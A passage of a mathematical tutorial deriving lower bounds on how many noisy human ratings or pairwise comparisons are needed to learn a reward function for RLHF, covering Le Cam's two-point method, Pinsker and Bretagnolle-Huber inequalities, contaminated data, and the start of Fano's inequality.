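# Fano's inequality and Le Cam's two-point method: lower bounds on learning rewards from noisy observations

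## Rewards, noisy observations and what a lower bound claims

In statistics, a lower bound is a proof that any method needs at least a certain amount of data to do a task. Two standard tools for proving one are Fano's inequality, from information theory, and Le Cam's two-point method, from mathematical statistics. Both apply to reward learning, the problem of inferring from people's judgements or behaviour how much they value different outcomes. This problem arises when engineers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a language model's answers, and engineers use those judgements to train a second model to score answers. They then train the language model further to give answers that score well. Human judgements are noisy and cost money, so it matters how many any method would need.

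Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. Suppose each possible answer has a hidden score. The user's choice is one noisy observation of two of these scores, and another user might have chosen the other answer.

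The reward is the unknown function that scores outcomes, and we represent it by a parameter vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries. For five unrelated candidate answers, $\theta$ can be the list of their scores, so $d=5$. When there are too many answers to score one by one, researchers usually describe each answer $a$ by $d$ numerical features $\phi(a)$ and set $r_\theta(a)=\theta^\top\phi(a)$. In RLHF, these features come from inside the language model. Liu and colleagues list 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

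### How rewards turn into data

An observation model is the rule giving the probability of each noisy observation when the reward is $\theta$. The simplest is a numeric rating. A person looks at answer $a$ and reports

$$Y = r_\theta(a) + Z,\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

the true score plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This is ordinary linear regression, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use it as their own first example.

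In a pairwise comparison the person only reports which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives option $a$ the win over option $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring option a 60% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. Thurstone's older model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. In it, the person perceives each score with Gaussian noise and picks whichever looks higher, so the probability is $\Phi(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and the noise is scaled so that the difference between the two perceived scores has variance 1. In both models the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons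 can therefore identify only reward differences.

In a demonstration, a person chooses among all the available actions. A common model assumes that in situation $s$ the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(s,a))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. As $\beta$ grows, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. The data then depend on $\theta$ only through which action is best in each situation, so many different rewards fit them equally well.

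### Estimators and their worst case

An estimator $\hat\theta$ is any function that turns $n$ observations into a guess at the reward. It can be an average, a neural network, or a constant that ignores the data. A loss measures how bad the guess is. The losses here mostly take the form $g(\rho(\hat\theta,\theta))$, where $\rho$ is a distance and $g$ is an increasing function; squared error is the case $g(t)=t^2$. The estimator's risk is its expected loss over fresh draws of the data, and it depends on the true $\theta$.

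That dependence makes "the best estimator" ambiguous. Kandasamy's course slides, *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, consider estimating one Gaussian mean, which here is the true score of one answer that $n$ people rate. The average rating has risk $\sigma^2/n$ at every $\theta$. Multiplying the average by a constant $\alpha$ changes the risk to $\theta^2(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma=1$, $n=25$ and $\alpha=0.8$, the shrunken estimate has risk 0.026 when the true score is 0 and 0.066 when it is 1, while the plain average has risk 0.04 in both cases. A constant guess of 1 has zero risk when the true score is 1, which no estimator can beat, but no single estimator has the lowest risk at every $\theta$.

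The usual way out is to judge an estimator by its worst case. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve over a stated class $\Theta$ of rewards:

$$R_n=\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb E_\theta\big[g(\rho(\hat\theta,\theta))\big].$$

A lower bound $R_n\ge \ell_n$ therefore means that for every estimator there is a reward in $\Theta$ on which its risk is at least $\ell_n$ (or as close to $\ell_n$ as one likes, if no single reward attains the supremum). This reward can differ from one estimator to the next. For example, the constant guess of 1 has a large error at $\theta=5$, while the average rating does no worse there than anywhere else. No single reward is hard for every estimator, because the constant estimator that returns that reward has no error on it. A minimax bound also does not imply that bad rewards are common. Scarlett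 and Cevher distinguish the minimax setting from the Bayesian one, which averages the risk over a prior distribution on $\theta$. If human preferences happen to avoid the hard part of $\Theta$, a minimax lower bound can be true and still overstate the risk of estimating them.

In practice, we often start with a target accuracy and ask for the sample complexity, which is the number $n$ of observations needed for error at most $\varepsilon$ with failure probability at most $\delta$, whatever the reward in $\Theta$. For a single answer with $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, averaging 385 ratings is enough, because the standard error of the average is just under 0.051 and 1.96 times that is less than 0.1. From here on, $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the dimension of $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy, $\delta$ is the failure probability, and logarithms are natural.

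### Upper bounds, and when the two meet

The figure of 385 ratings is an upper bound on the sample complexity, because one estimator achieves small error for every reward with that many ratings. The calculation doesn't rule out a better method that needs only 200. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every possible method, including those not yet invented.

When the upper and lower bounds on the minimax risk $R_n$ coincide, they determine it exactly, as they do for the Gaussian rating under squared error. The average rating has risk $\sigma^2/n$, so $R_n\le\sigma^2/n$. For the lower bound, Kandasamy draws $\theta$ from $\mathcal N(0,\tau^2)$ and uses the fact that an estimator's worst-case risk is at least as large as its average risk. The smallest possible average risk under this prior is $1/(1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2)$, which approaches $\sigma^2/n$ as $\tau$ grows. With $\sigma=1$ and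 $n=25$, it is 0.0385 for $\tau=1$ and 0.03998 for $\tau=10$, and the limit is 0.04. So no estimator has a lower worst-case risk than the average rating.

More often the bounds agree only up to a constant factor. For example, when estimating a coin's probability of heads from $n$ flips, the observed frequency has worst-case risk $1/(4n)$. The minimax risk is $1/(4(\sqrt n+1)^2)$, achieved by an estimator that pulls the frequency slightly towards one half. At $n=100$ these are 0.0025 and 0.0021. Both shrink like $1/n$, so statisticians call the frequency "rate-optimal". Most matching bounds in reward learning agree only in this looser sense, which allows even a constant factor of 50, so a labelling budget based on them could be far off.

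### Three measures of how far apart two data sources are

Choosing a convenient prior works poorly outside simple models, because it requires computing the best estimator under that prior. The more general approach is to determine whether a few rewards can be distinguished from the data, which requires measuring the difference between the distributions those rewards produce. Two coins illustrate the three measures in use. Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In reward terms, $P$ is a Bradley-Terry comparison of two equally good answers, and $Q$ is a comparison of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.405.

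Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For one toss, the event is "heads" and the distance is 0.1. Oechtering proves in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning* that the two error probabilities of the best test between $P$ and $Q$ add up to one minus the total variation. So if the two coins are equally likely beforehand, even the best guess after one toss is wrong 45% of the time.

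KL divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(Y)}{P(Y)}\right]=0.6\log 1.2+0.4\log 0.8\approx 0.0201 .$$

KL divergence is measured here in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is not symmetric, though here the reverse direction gives 0.0204, nearly the same value. For two ratings with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and common variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

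Mutual information measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about a hidden choice. If a friend picks coin $P$ or $Q$ at random, the uncertainty about the choice $V$ is $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats. Seeing the result $Y$ of one toss of the chosen coin removes 0.0051 nats of it on average, or 0.0073 bits. In general, when $V$ is uniform over $M$ sources, mutual information is the average KL divergence from each source $P_v$ to their mixture $\bar P$, $I(V;Y)=\frac1M\sum_v \mathrm{KL}(P_v\|\bar P)$.

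For repeated observations the measures part company. The likelihood of independent observations is a product, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^{n}\|P^{n})=\mathbb E_{Q^n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{Q(Y_i)}{P(Y_i)}\right]=n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Total variation follows no such rule. It cannot, since it never exceeds 1.

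| Tosses $n$ | KL divergence $(Q^n\|P^n)$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.69 |

The second toss adds almost nothing to the total variation and the third adds a good deal more. For large $n$ the distance behaves like $1-\exp(-nC)$, where $C$ is the Chernoff information between the two distributions. Kontorovich (2026), in *A homogenization principle for total variation*, quotes this standard result and adds that no comparably simple formula is known for observations with different distributions. (Even for identical tosses the formula only gets the exponent right. At $n=100$ it gives 0.40, while the table has 0.69.) Observations with different distributions are normal in reward learning, where people compare different pairs of answers. One of Kontorovich's examples shows that averaging the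 distributions can erase the distance. One experiment tosses two fair coins, and the other tosses two coins with heads probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation between the experiments is 0.11, but it drops to zero if each coin is replaced by the average of its pair. The KL divergence is still the sum of the two coins' separate divergences, about 0.04.

So in practice we compute the KL divergence first, because it is $n$ times the value for one observation, and then use it to bound the total variation, for example with Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL}\ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. For 25 tosses, this gives an upper bound of 0.50 on the total variation, whose true value is 0.39. If the observations are independent given $V$, their mutual information with $V$ is at most the sum of the individual terms, $I(V;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\le\sum_i I(V;Y_i)$. By this bound, a hundred tosses can remove at most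 0.51 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about $V$.

### From estimation to testing

Every lower bound from here on uses the same argument, which turns a good estimator into a good way to guess which of several candidate rewards produced the observations. Scarlett and Cevher, Kandasamy, and Oechtering all give this argument, with slightly different constants.

We choose $M$ rewards $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ from $\Theta$, called the hard instances, with $\rho(\theta_j,\theta_k)\ge2\varepsilon$ for all $j\ne k$. A set with this spacing is called a packing. We draw an index $V$ uniformly from $1,\dots,M$, generate the $n$ observations from $\theta_V$, and apply an arbitrary estimator $\hat\theta$ to them. We then define a test $\psi$ as the index of the instance closest to $\hat\theta$.

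Suppose the truth is $\theta_v$ and the estimate lands within $\varepsilon$ of it. By the triangle inequality, any other instance $\theta_k$ satisfies

$$\rho(\hat\theta,\theta_k)\ \ge\ \rho(\theta_v,\theta_k)-\rho(\hat\theta,\theta_v)\ >\ 2\varepsilon-\varepsilon=\varepsilon ,$$

so $\theta_v$ is the closest and the test is right. An accurate estimate identifies the true instance. Turned round, whenever the test is wrong the estimate was off by at least $\varepsilon$, which gives $\mathbb P_{\theta_v}(\rho(\hat\theta,\theta_v)\ge\varepsilon)\ge\mathbb P_{\theta_v}(\psi\ne v)$.

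The rest is bookkeeping. Markov's inequality bounds the expected loss below by $g(\varepsilon)$ times the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$. The worst reward in $\Theta$ is at least as bad as the worst of the $M$ instances, and that one is at least as bad as their average. Since the test built from $\hat\theta$ can do no better than the best test of all,

$$R_n\ \ge\ g(\varepsilon)\cdot\inf_\psi\ \frac1M\sum_{v=1}^M\mathbb P_{\theta_v}(\psi\neq v).$$

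The same argument, without Markov's inequality, gives a lower bound on sample complexity. If every test based on $n$ observations has an average error probability above $\delta$, then every estimator has an error of $\varepsilon$ or more on some reward with probability above $\delta$, so $n$ observations are too few.

The right-hand side no longer involves the estimator, only the problem of guessing which of $M$ chosen rewards produced the observations. Guessing is easier than estimation because the guesser knows the list of candidates and the estimator does not, so if guessing is hard, estimation is too. Success at guessing does not guarantee success at estimation, since a learner who can tell the $M$ rewards apart may still do badly on all the others.

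The extreme case of the argument is adding a constant to every score, a shift that comparisons cannot identify. The original and shifted rewards produce comparison data with the same distribution, so the KL divergence is zero for every $n$ and no test does better than a coin flip. If $\rho$ counts the shift as an error, the risk is at least $g(\varepsilon)/2$ however many comparisons anyone collects, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily large because the constant can be. Work on comparisons therefore fixes the scores to sum to zero or measures error only in differences between scores.

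Some losses are not distances. When the learner outputs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, the natural loss is the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy. Kandasamy covers such cases by defining separation in terms of the loss. Two instances are separated at level $\varepsilon$ if any output with loss at most $\varepsilon$ on one has loss at least $\varepsilon$ on the other. The proof then doesn't need the triangle inequality.

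### Far apart in loss, close in data

As the instances move apart, the factor $g(\varepsilon)$ grows, but the error of the best test shrinks because rewards that differ more usually produce data that differ more. Every construction has to balance these two effects. For example, suppose a single answer has 100 ratings with $\sigma=1$, the loss is squared error, and the two candidate scores are 0 and $2\varepsilon$. The best test checks whether the average rating is above or below $\varepsilon$.

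| $\varepsilon$ | KL divergence over 100 ratings | Error of the best test | Resulting lower bound on $R_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 48% | 0.000012 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 16% | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.00003% | 0.00000007 |

All three bounds are correct, and the true minimax risk is 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, the test can barely distinguish the two scores, but confusing them causes almost no error. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, confusing them would cause a large error but almost never happens. The useful choice makes the KL divergence over the whole dataset around one or two nats, so $\varepsilon$ has to shrink like $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which gives the $1/n$ rate for squared error. Le Cam's method is the general form of this two-instance argument.

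The number of instances is also a choice. Scarlett and Cevher use vectors with a single non-zero entry, equal to $+b$ or $-b$. In reward terms, only one of the $d$ features matters, and the learner has to find out which one and in which direction. That makes $M=2d$ instances, or 8,192 for the features of LLaMA 7B, with every two at least $\sqrt2\,b$ apart. If each feature of an answer is $+1$ or $-1$, the KL divergence per rating between any two instances is at most $2b^2/\sigma^2$, however large $d$ is. Extra features therefore add instances without making any two of them easier to tell apart, and Fano's inequality gives a stronger bound. In general, though, packing more and more instances into a bounded region forces some of them close together, and then $\varepsilon$ has to fall. Scarlett and Cevher, who concede that choosing the set is often considered "somewhat of an art", describe three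 ways to find a good one: write it down explicitly, prove by a probabilistic argument that it exists, or fill the whole space as densely as the spacing allows.

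## Le Cam's two-point method

The total variation distance between two hard instances exactly determines the error of the best test between them. Le Cam's method uses this to derive a lower bound on the minimax risk.

### The theorem and its proof

Take two rewards $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ in $\Theta$, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the whole dataset under each. Let $L(\theta,a)\ge0$ be the loss when the reward is $\theta$ and the learner outputs $a$, which may be an estimate of the reward or a policy. The method needs a loss for which no single output is good under both rewards. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, writes this separation condition as

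$$L(\theta_0,a)+L(\theta_1,a)\ \ge\ \Delta>0\qquad\text{for every output }a,$$

and under it every learner $T$ satisfies

$$\max_{\theta\in\{\theta_0,\theta_1\}}\mathbb E_\theta[L(\theta,T)]\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\bigr).$$

Since both rewards belong to $\Theta$, the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the minimax risk $R_n$. The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent or people to follow the Bradley-Terry model. We use such assumptions only when we calculate the total variation.

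Suppose the reward gap $r(a)-r(b)$ between two answers is either $+0.2$ or $-0.2$. If the learner must name the better answer and a mistake has loss 1, either output is wrong under one of the two rewards, so $\Delta=1$. If the learner instead outputs a policy that shows answer $a$ with probability $\pi$, it loses $0.2(1-\pi)$ in expected reward when the gap is $+0.2$ and $0.2\pi$ when the gap is $-0.2$. These losses add up to 0.2 for every $\pi$, so $\Delta=0.2$. But if the learner may reply "too close to call" with zero loss, then $\Delta=0$ and the theorem gives only the trivial lower bound of 0.

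The proof starts with testing. A test picks $\theta_1$ when the dataset falls in some set $A$ and $\theta_0$ otherwise. Its two error probabilities add up to

$$P_0(A)+P_1(A^c)=1-\bigl(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\bigr).$$

The difference in brackets is at most $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$, with equality when $A$ is the set of datasets more probable under $\theta_1$. So the smallest possible sum is $1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$. On each dataset $x$, the best test is wrong only under the reward that makes $x$ less probable, so this minimum also equals $\sum_x\min(P_0(x),P_1(x))$, or the corresponding integral for continuous data.

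Now take any learner $T$ and add its risks under the two rewards:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{\theta_0}L(\theta_0,T)+\mathbb E_{\theta_1}L(\theta_1,T)
&=\sum_x\bigl[P_0(x)L(\theta_0,T(x))+P_1(x)L(\theta_1,T(x))\bigr]\\
&\ge\sum_x\min(P_0(x),P_1(x))\,\bigl[L(\theta_0,T(x))+L(\theta_1,T(x))\bigr]\\
&\ge\Delta\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The larger of the two risks is at least half their sum, which is the theorem.

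When the loss compares one reward with another, a weak form of the triangle inequality is enough for separation. IISc's *Reduction to hypothesis testing*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, assumes a symmetric loss with

$$\ell(\theta_0,\theta_1)\le\alpha\,\bigl(\ell(\theta_0,\theta)+\ell(\theta,\theta_1)\bigr)$$

for every $\theta$. Then $\Delta=\ell(\theta_0,\theta_1)/\alpha$, and the bound is $\frac{\ell(\theta_0,\theta_1)}{2\alpha}(1-\mathrm{TV})$. The notes prove it by turning the estimate into a randomised test, which picks $\theta_0$ with probability $\ell(\theta_1,\hat\theta)/(\ell(\theta_0,\hat\theta)+\ell(\theta_1,\hat\theta))$. The closer the estimate is to $\theta_0$, the more often the test picks $\theta_0$, so a small expected loss implies a small error probability.

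Absolute error has $\alpha=1$ and squared error has $\alpha=2$. For squared error and two scores $2\varepsilon$ apart, the bound is $\varepsilon^2(1-\mathrm{TV})$, twice what the nearest-instance test gives. It is larger because it counts the loss under both rewards. An estimate halfway between the two scores has loss $\varepsilon^2$ under each, but the nearest-instance argument counts only one of these losses. If the data carry no information, the halfway estimate is best and the bound is exact. For a single Gaussian observation of variance $\sigma^2$, Han chooses the best spacing and gets $0.332\sigma^2$, about a third of the true minimax risk.

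### Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber

For $n$ comparisons the KL divergence is much easier to calculate than the total variation. Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, lists two inequalities that lead from one to the other. Pinsker's inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)},$$

and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is

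$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}\le1-\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

Both have short proofs. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove Pinsker's in *Fano's inequality for random variables* by reducing it to a comparison of two coins. Let $A$ be the event whose probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ differ most, with $p=P(A)$ and $q=Q(A)$. Recording only whether $A$ happened cannot increase the KL divergence, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is at least the divergence between coins with heads probabilities $p$ and $q$. As a function of $p$, the coins' divergence has value and slope zero at $p=q$, and its second derivative is $1/(p(1-p))\ge4$. The coins' divergence is therefore at least $2(p-q)^2=2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$.

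For Bretagnolle-Huber, define the overlap $B=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when no dataset can come from both. Since $\sum_x\min(P,Q)=1-\mathrm{TV}$ and $\sum_x\max(P,Q)=1+\mathrm{TV}$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$B^2=\Bigl(\sum_x\sqrt{\min(P,Q)\max(P,Q)}\Bigr)^2\le(1-\mathrm{TV})(1+\mathrm{TV})=1-\mathrm{TV}^2 .$$

Jensen's inequality gives $B=\mathbb E_P\bigl[e^{-\frac12\log(P/Q)}\bigr]\ge e^{-\frac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$. Together these give $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}\le1-\mathrm{TV}^2$, which rearranges to the inequality.

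Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound when the divergence is small. At a KL divergence of 0.1, it limits the total variation to 0.22, while the square-root form of Bretagnolle-Huber allows 0.31. Bretagnolle-Huber becomes tighter above a divergence of about 1.6, a threshold that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also gives. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality is vacuous at divergences of 2 or more, because its upper bound is then at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound is always below 1.

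The failure probability $\delta$ therefore decides which one to use. If a learner has to name the true reward with error at most $\delta$ in both cases, the two error probabilities add up to at most $2\delta$, so the total variation has to be at least $1-2\delta$. With $k$ for the KL divergence of one observation, the two inequalities then require

$$nk\ge2(1-2\delta)^2\quad\text{(Pinsker)},\qquad nk\ge\log\frac1{4\delta}\quad\text{(Bretagnolle-Huber)}.$$

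These requirements cross just below $\delta=0.05$. Pinsker's never exceeds 2, however small $\delta$ is, while the other grows without limit.

### An answer that wins 55% of the time

The two answers from earlier have a reward gap of $+0.2$ or $-0.2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one wins a comparison with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-0.2})\approx0.55$. How many comparisons does it take to tell which answer is better?

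The KL divergence between a coin with heads probability $p$ and one with heads probability $1-p$ is

$$k=p\log\frac p{1-p}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}p=(2p-1)\log\frac p{1-p}.$$

The logarithm equals the reward gap, 0.2, and $2p-1=\tanh(0.1)\approx0.0997$, so $k=0.2\tanh(0.1)\approx0.0199$ nats per comparison. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same quantity as $4\eta\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\eta)$, for coins with heads probabilities $\frac12+\eta$ and $\frac12-\eta$.

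For $\delta=0.05$, Pinsker's inequality requires $1.62/0.0199$ comparisons and Bretagnolle-Huber requires $\log5/0.0199$, about 81 either way. For $\delta=0.001$, Bretagnolle-Huber requires 277 and Pinsker only 100.

In this problem we can compare the bounds with the number of comparisons actually needed. The likelihood ratio depends only on how many comparisons each answer won, and the two rewards are mirror images, so the best test is a majority vote. It needs about 270 comparisons to reach a 5% error rate. The lower bound of 81 is correct, but a majority vote over 81 comparisons would pick the wrong answer roughly 18% of the time.

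Part of the slack is easy to remove. Gerchinovitz and colleagues replace the factor $\frac12$ in the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality with $e^{-1/e}\approx0.69$, which raises the bound from 81 to 98. Stopping halfway through the proof above and keeping the overlap $B$ improves the bound more. For $n$ independent comparisons, $B$ is the $n$-th power of its value for one comparison, which is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\approx0.9950$. The lecture slides *Minimax lower bounds* present this intermediate bound as Le Cam's inequality, in terms of the Hellinger distance $H$, where $H^2=2(1-B)$.

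| Method | Comparisons for $\delta=0.05$ | Comparisons for $\delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 82 | 100 |
| Bretagnolle-Huber, factor ½ | 81 | 277 |
| Bretagnolle-Huber, factor 0.69 | 98 | 294 |
| Hellinger distance | 167 | 554 |
| Majority vote (enough) | about 270 | about 950 |

As $\delta$ shrinks further, the majority vote needs close to four times as many comparisons as the Bretagnolle-Huber bound requires, because its error falls like $e^{-nC}$, where the Chernoff information $C$ is about 0.0050 here, a quarter of the KL divergence $k$. Scarlett's slides give a case where the KL divergence is the right exponent. If a test may be wrong 1% of the time under one reward, its error under the other can fall as fast as $e^{-nk}$. A learner cannot reach that rate if both errors must vanish.

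Constants like these can settle practical questions, such as whether any method can estimate one answer's score to within 0.1 with 95% probability from 200 Gaussian ratings with $\sigma=1$. Averaging 385 ratings is enough. Two scores just over 0.2 apart have a KL divergence of about 0.02 per rating, so Bretagnolle-Huber again shows only that at least 81 ratings are needed, which doesn't rule out 200. For Gaussian ratings, however, we can calculate the total variation exactly. As the spacing shrinks to 0.2, the best test's error after $n$ ratings approaches $\Phi(-0.1\sqrt n)$, which stays above 5% until $n=271$, so 200 ratings are too few for any method.

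### The price of a small gap

For a general gap of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the divergence per comparison is $k=\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)\le\varepsilon^2/2$. Substituting this into the Bretagnolle-Huber requirement gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1{4\delta}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability of a majority vote by $\exp(-\frac12n\tanh^2(\varepsilon/2))$, so about $8\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough when the gap is small. Together with the lower bound, this shows that the number of comparisons needed is of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The lower bound also applies to estimating the gap with error below $\varepsilon$, because such an estimate determines the gap's sign.

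The required number of comparisons depends much more strongly on the gap than on the failure probability. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 at $\delta=0.05$ raises the requirement from 81 comparisons to 8,048. Reducing the failure probability by a factor of 50, from 0.05 to 0.001, at a gap of 0.2 raises it only from 81 to 277.

*Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions* (Le Cam, 1973) related testing to sample size through the Hellinger distance. If $n$ observations permit a good but imperfect test between two parameters, then $\sqrt n$ times their Hellinger distance is bounded away from both zero and infinity. For comparisons, that distance is proportional to $\varepsilon$ when the gap is small, which again gives the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule. Estimators achieve the rate set by tests in the usual models with finitely many parameters. Le Cam showed that they can fail to do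 so in general, and that restricting the dimension of the parameter set, in a suitable sense, prevents this.

The exponent 2 comes from the noise model. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, consider observations spread uniformly between $\theta$ and $\theta+1$, as if a rater overstated the true score by a random amount between 0 and 1. If the two candidate scores are 0 and $2\varepsilon$, a rating below $2\varepsilon$ is impossible under the second and a rating above 1 is impossible under the first. The KL divergence is therefore infinite in both directions, so Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber give only trivial bounds. The Hellinger distance still gives a useful lower bound on the squared error, of order $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, so the number of ratings needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, calculating the total variation exactly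 gives a minimum of 114 ratings under uniform noise, compared with 2,255 under Gaussian noise of the same variance. Balakrishnan and Tong note that matching upper bounds are easy to construct, so learning is this much faster when the noise has sharp cutoffs.

### Choosing the two points

The theorem holds for every pair of rewards, but most pairs give weak bounds. Han's recipe is to choose a pair whose target quantities differ as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence of one observation below $c/n$ for a constant $c$.

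His own example shows how much the choice of pair matters. The task is to estimate the entropy of a distribution over $k$ options, which measures how evenly people's choices are spread among them. One pair consists of the uniform distribution and a version with half of the probabilities raised by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and the other half lowered by the same fraction. The entropies differ by order $\varepsilon^2$, and the KL divergence is also of order $\varepsilon^2$. A better pair starts from a distribution that gives one option probability $\frac12$ and divides the rest equally, then moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other options' probability to that one. The KL divergence is again of order $\varepsilon^2$, but the entropies now differ by order $\varepsilon\log k$. With $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the first pair gives a squared-error bound of order $1/n^2$, which is valid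 but too weak to be useful, and the second gives a bound of order $(\log k)^2/n$.

Han advises using two points mainly when the target is low-dimensional. The resulting bounds are often loose for high-dimensional parameters, according to the IISc notes. Yu's (1997) chapter *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* compares the method with Assouad's and Fano's, which use more instances. A blog post of the same name reproduces her version of the lemma, which replaces the two rewards with two well-separated sets and allows mixtures of the distributions within each set.

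### When the data are identical

If two rewards give the data the same distribution, the total variation is zero for every $n$, and the theorem becomes

$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac\Delta2\qquad\text{for every }n.$$

If two rewards produce the same distribution of observations, the learner cannot tell them apart at any sample size. Adding a constant to every score, for example, leaves the distribution of comparisons unchanged, but the learner can ignore that difference. The limit matters more when the two rewards disagree about which answer is better.

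Han gives a construction that produces such cases, in which a fraction $\eta$ of the observations comes from an arbitrary source instead of the model. If the total variation between the distributions of honest data under the two rewards is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$, then some choice of bad data under each reward makes the two mixtures identical. For the 55% example, the total variation of one comparison is 0.0997, so $\eta=9.1\%$ is enough. When answer $a$ is better, honest users choose it 55% of the time and the bad 9.1% always vote against it. When answer $b$ is better, the bad voters always vote for $a$. In both cases $a$ wins exactly half of the comparisons, so the learner can only guess which answer is better, even after a million comparisons.

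Below this threshold, the number of comparisons needed is finite but rises quickly. If 5% of the votes are bad in the same way, the better answer wins 52.2% of the time, and the Bretagnolle-Huber lower bound rises from 81 comparisons to 403. For Gaussian observations, Han's two-point argument gives a minimax squared error of at least order $1/n+\eta^2$. More data reduce only the first term.

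## Fano's inequality

Le Cam's bound doesn't grow with the number of scores the learner must estimate. Suppose each observation is a reading of all $d$ scores, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each score. Any two reward vectors lie on a line, and only the noise along that line makes them hard to tell apart. Under total squared error, two instances therefore give a bound of at best $0.332\sigma^2/n$ for any $d$, while the average of $n$ readings has risk $d\sigma^2/n$. A lower bound that grows with $d$ requires more than two instances, and Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can guess which of $M$ instances is true.

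Robert Fano derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar on information theory at MIT. Scarlett and Cevher cite his 1952 class notes for course 6.574, "Transmission of Information", and he later included the result in his 1961 textbook of the same name. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2019) also credits him with the inequality. In the communication problem Fano studied, a sender picks one of $M$ messages, a noisy channel garbles it, and a receiver guesses which message was sent. In reward learning, the index of the true reward replaces the message, and human judgements replace the channel. According to Scarlett and Cevher, Ibragimov and Khasminskii brought the method to the estimation of continuous quantities in 1977.

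### Two questions about a guess

Let $V$ be the index of the true instance and $\hat V$ a guess at it, with error probability $P_e=\mathbb P(\hat V\ne V)$. The entropy $H(V)=\sum_v p_v\log(1/p_v)$ measures the uncertainty about $V$, and equals $\log M$ when all $M$ instances are equally likely. The conditional entropy $H(V|\hat V)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the guess, so $I(V;\hat V)=H(V)-H(V|\hat V)$. Fano's inequality states that

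$$H(V|\hat V)\ \le\ H_2(P_e)+P_e\log(M-1),\qquad H_2(p)=p\log\frac1p+(1-p)\log\frac1{1-p}.$$

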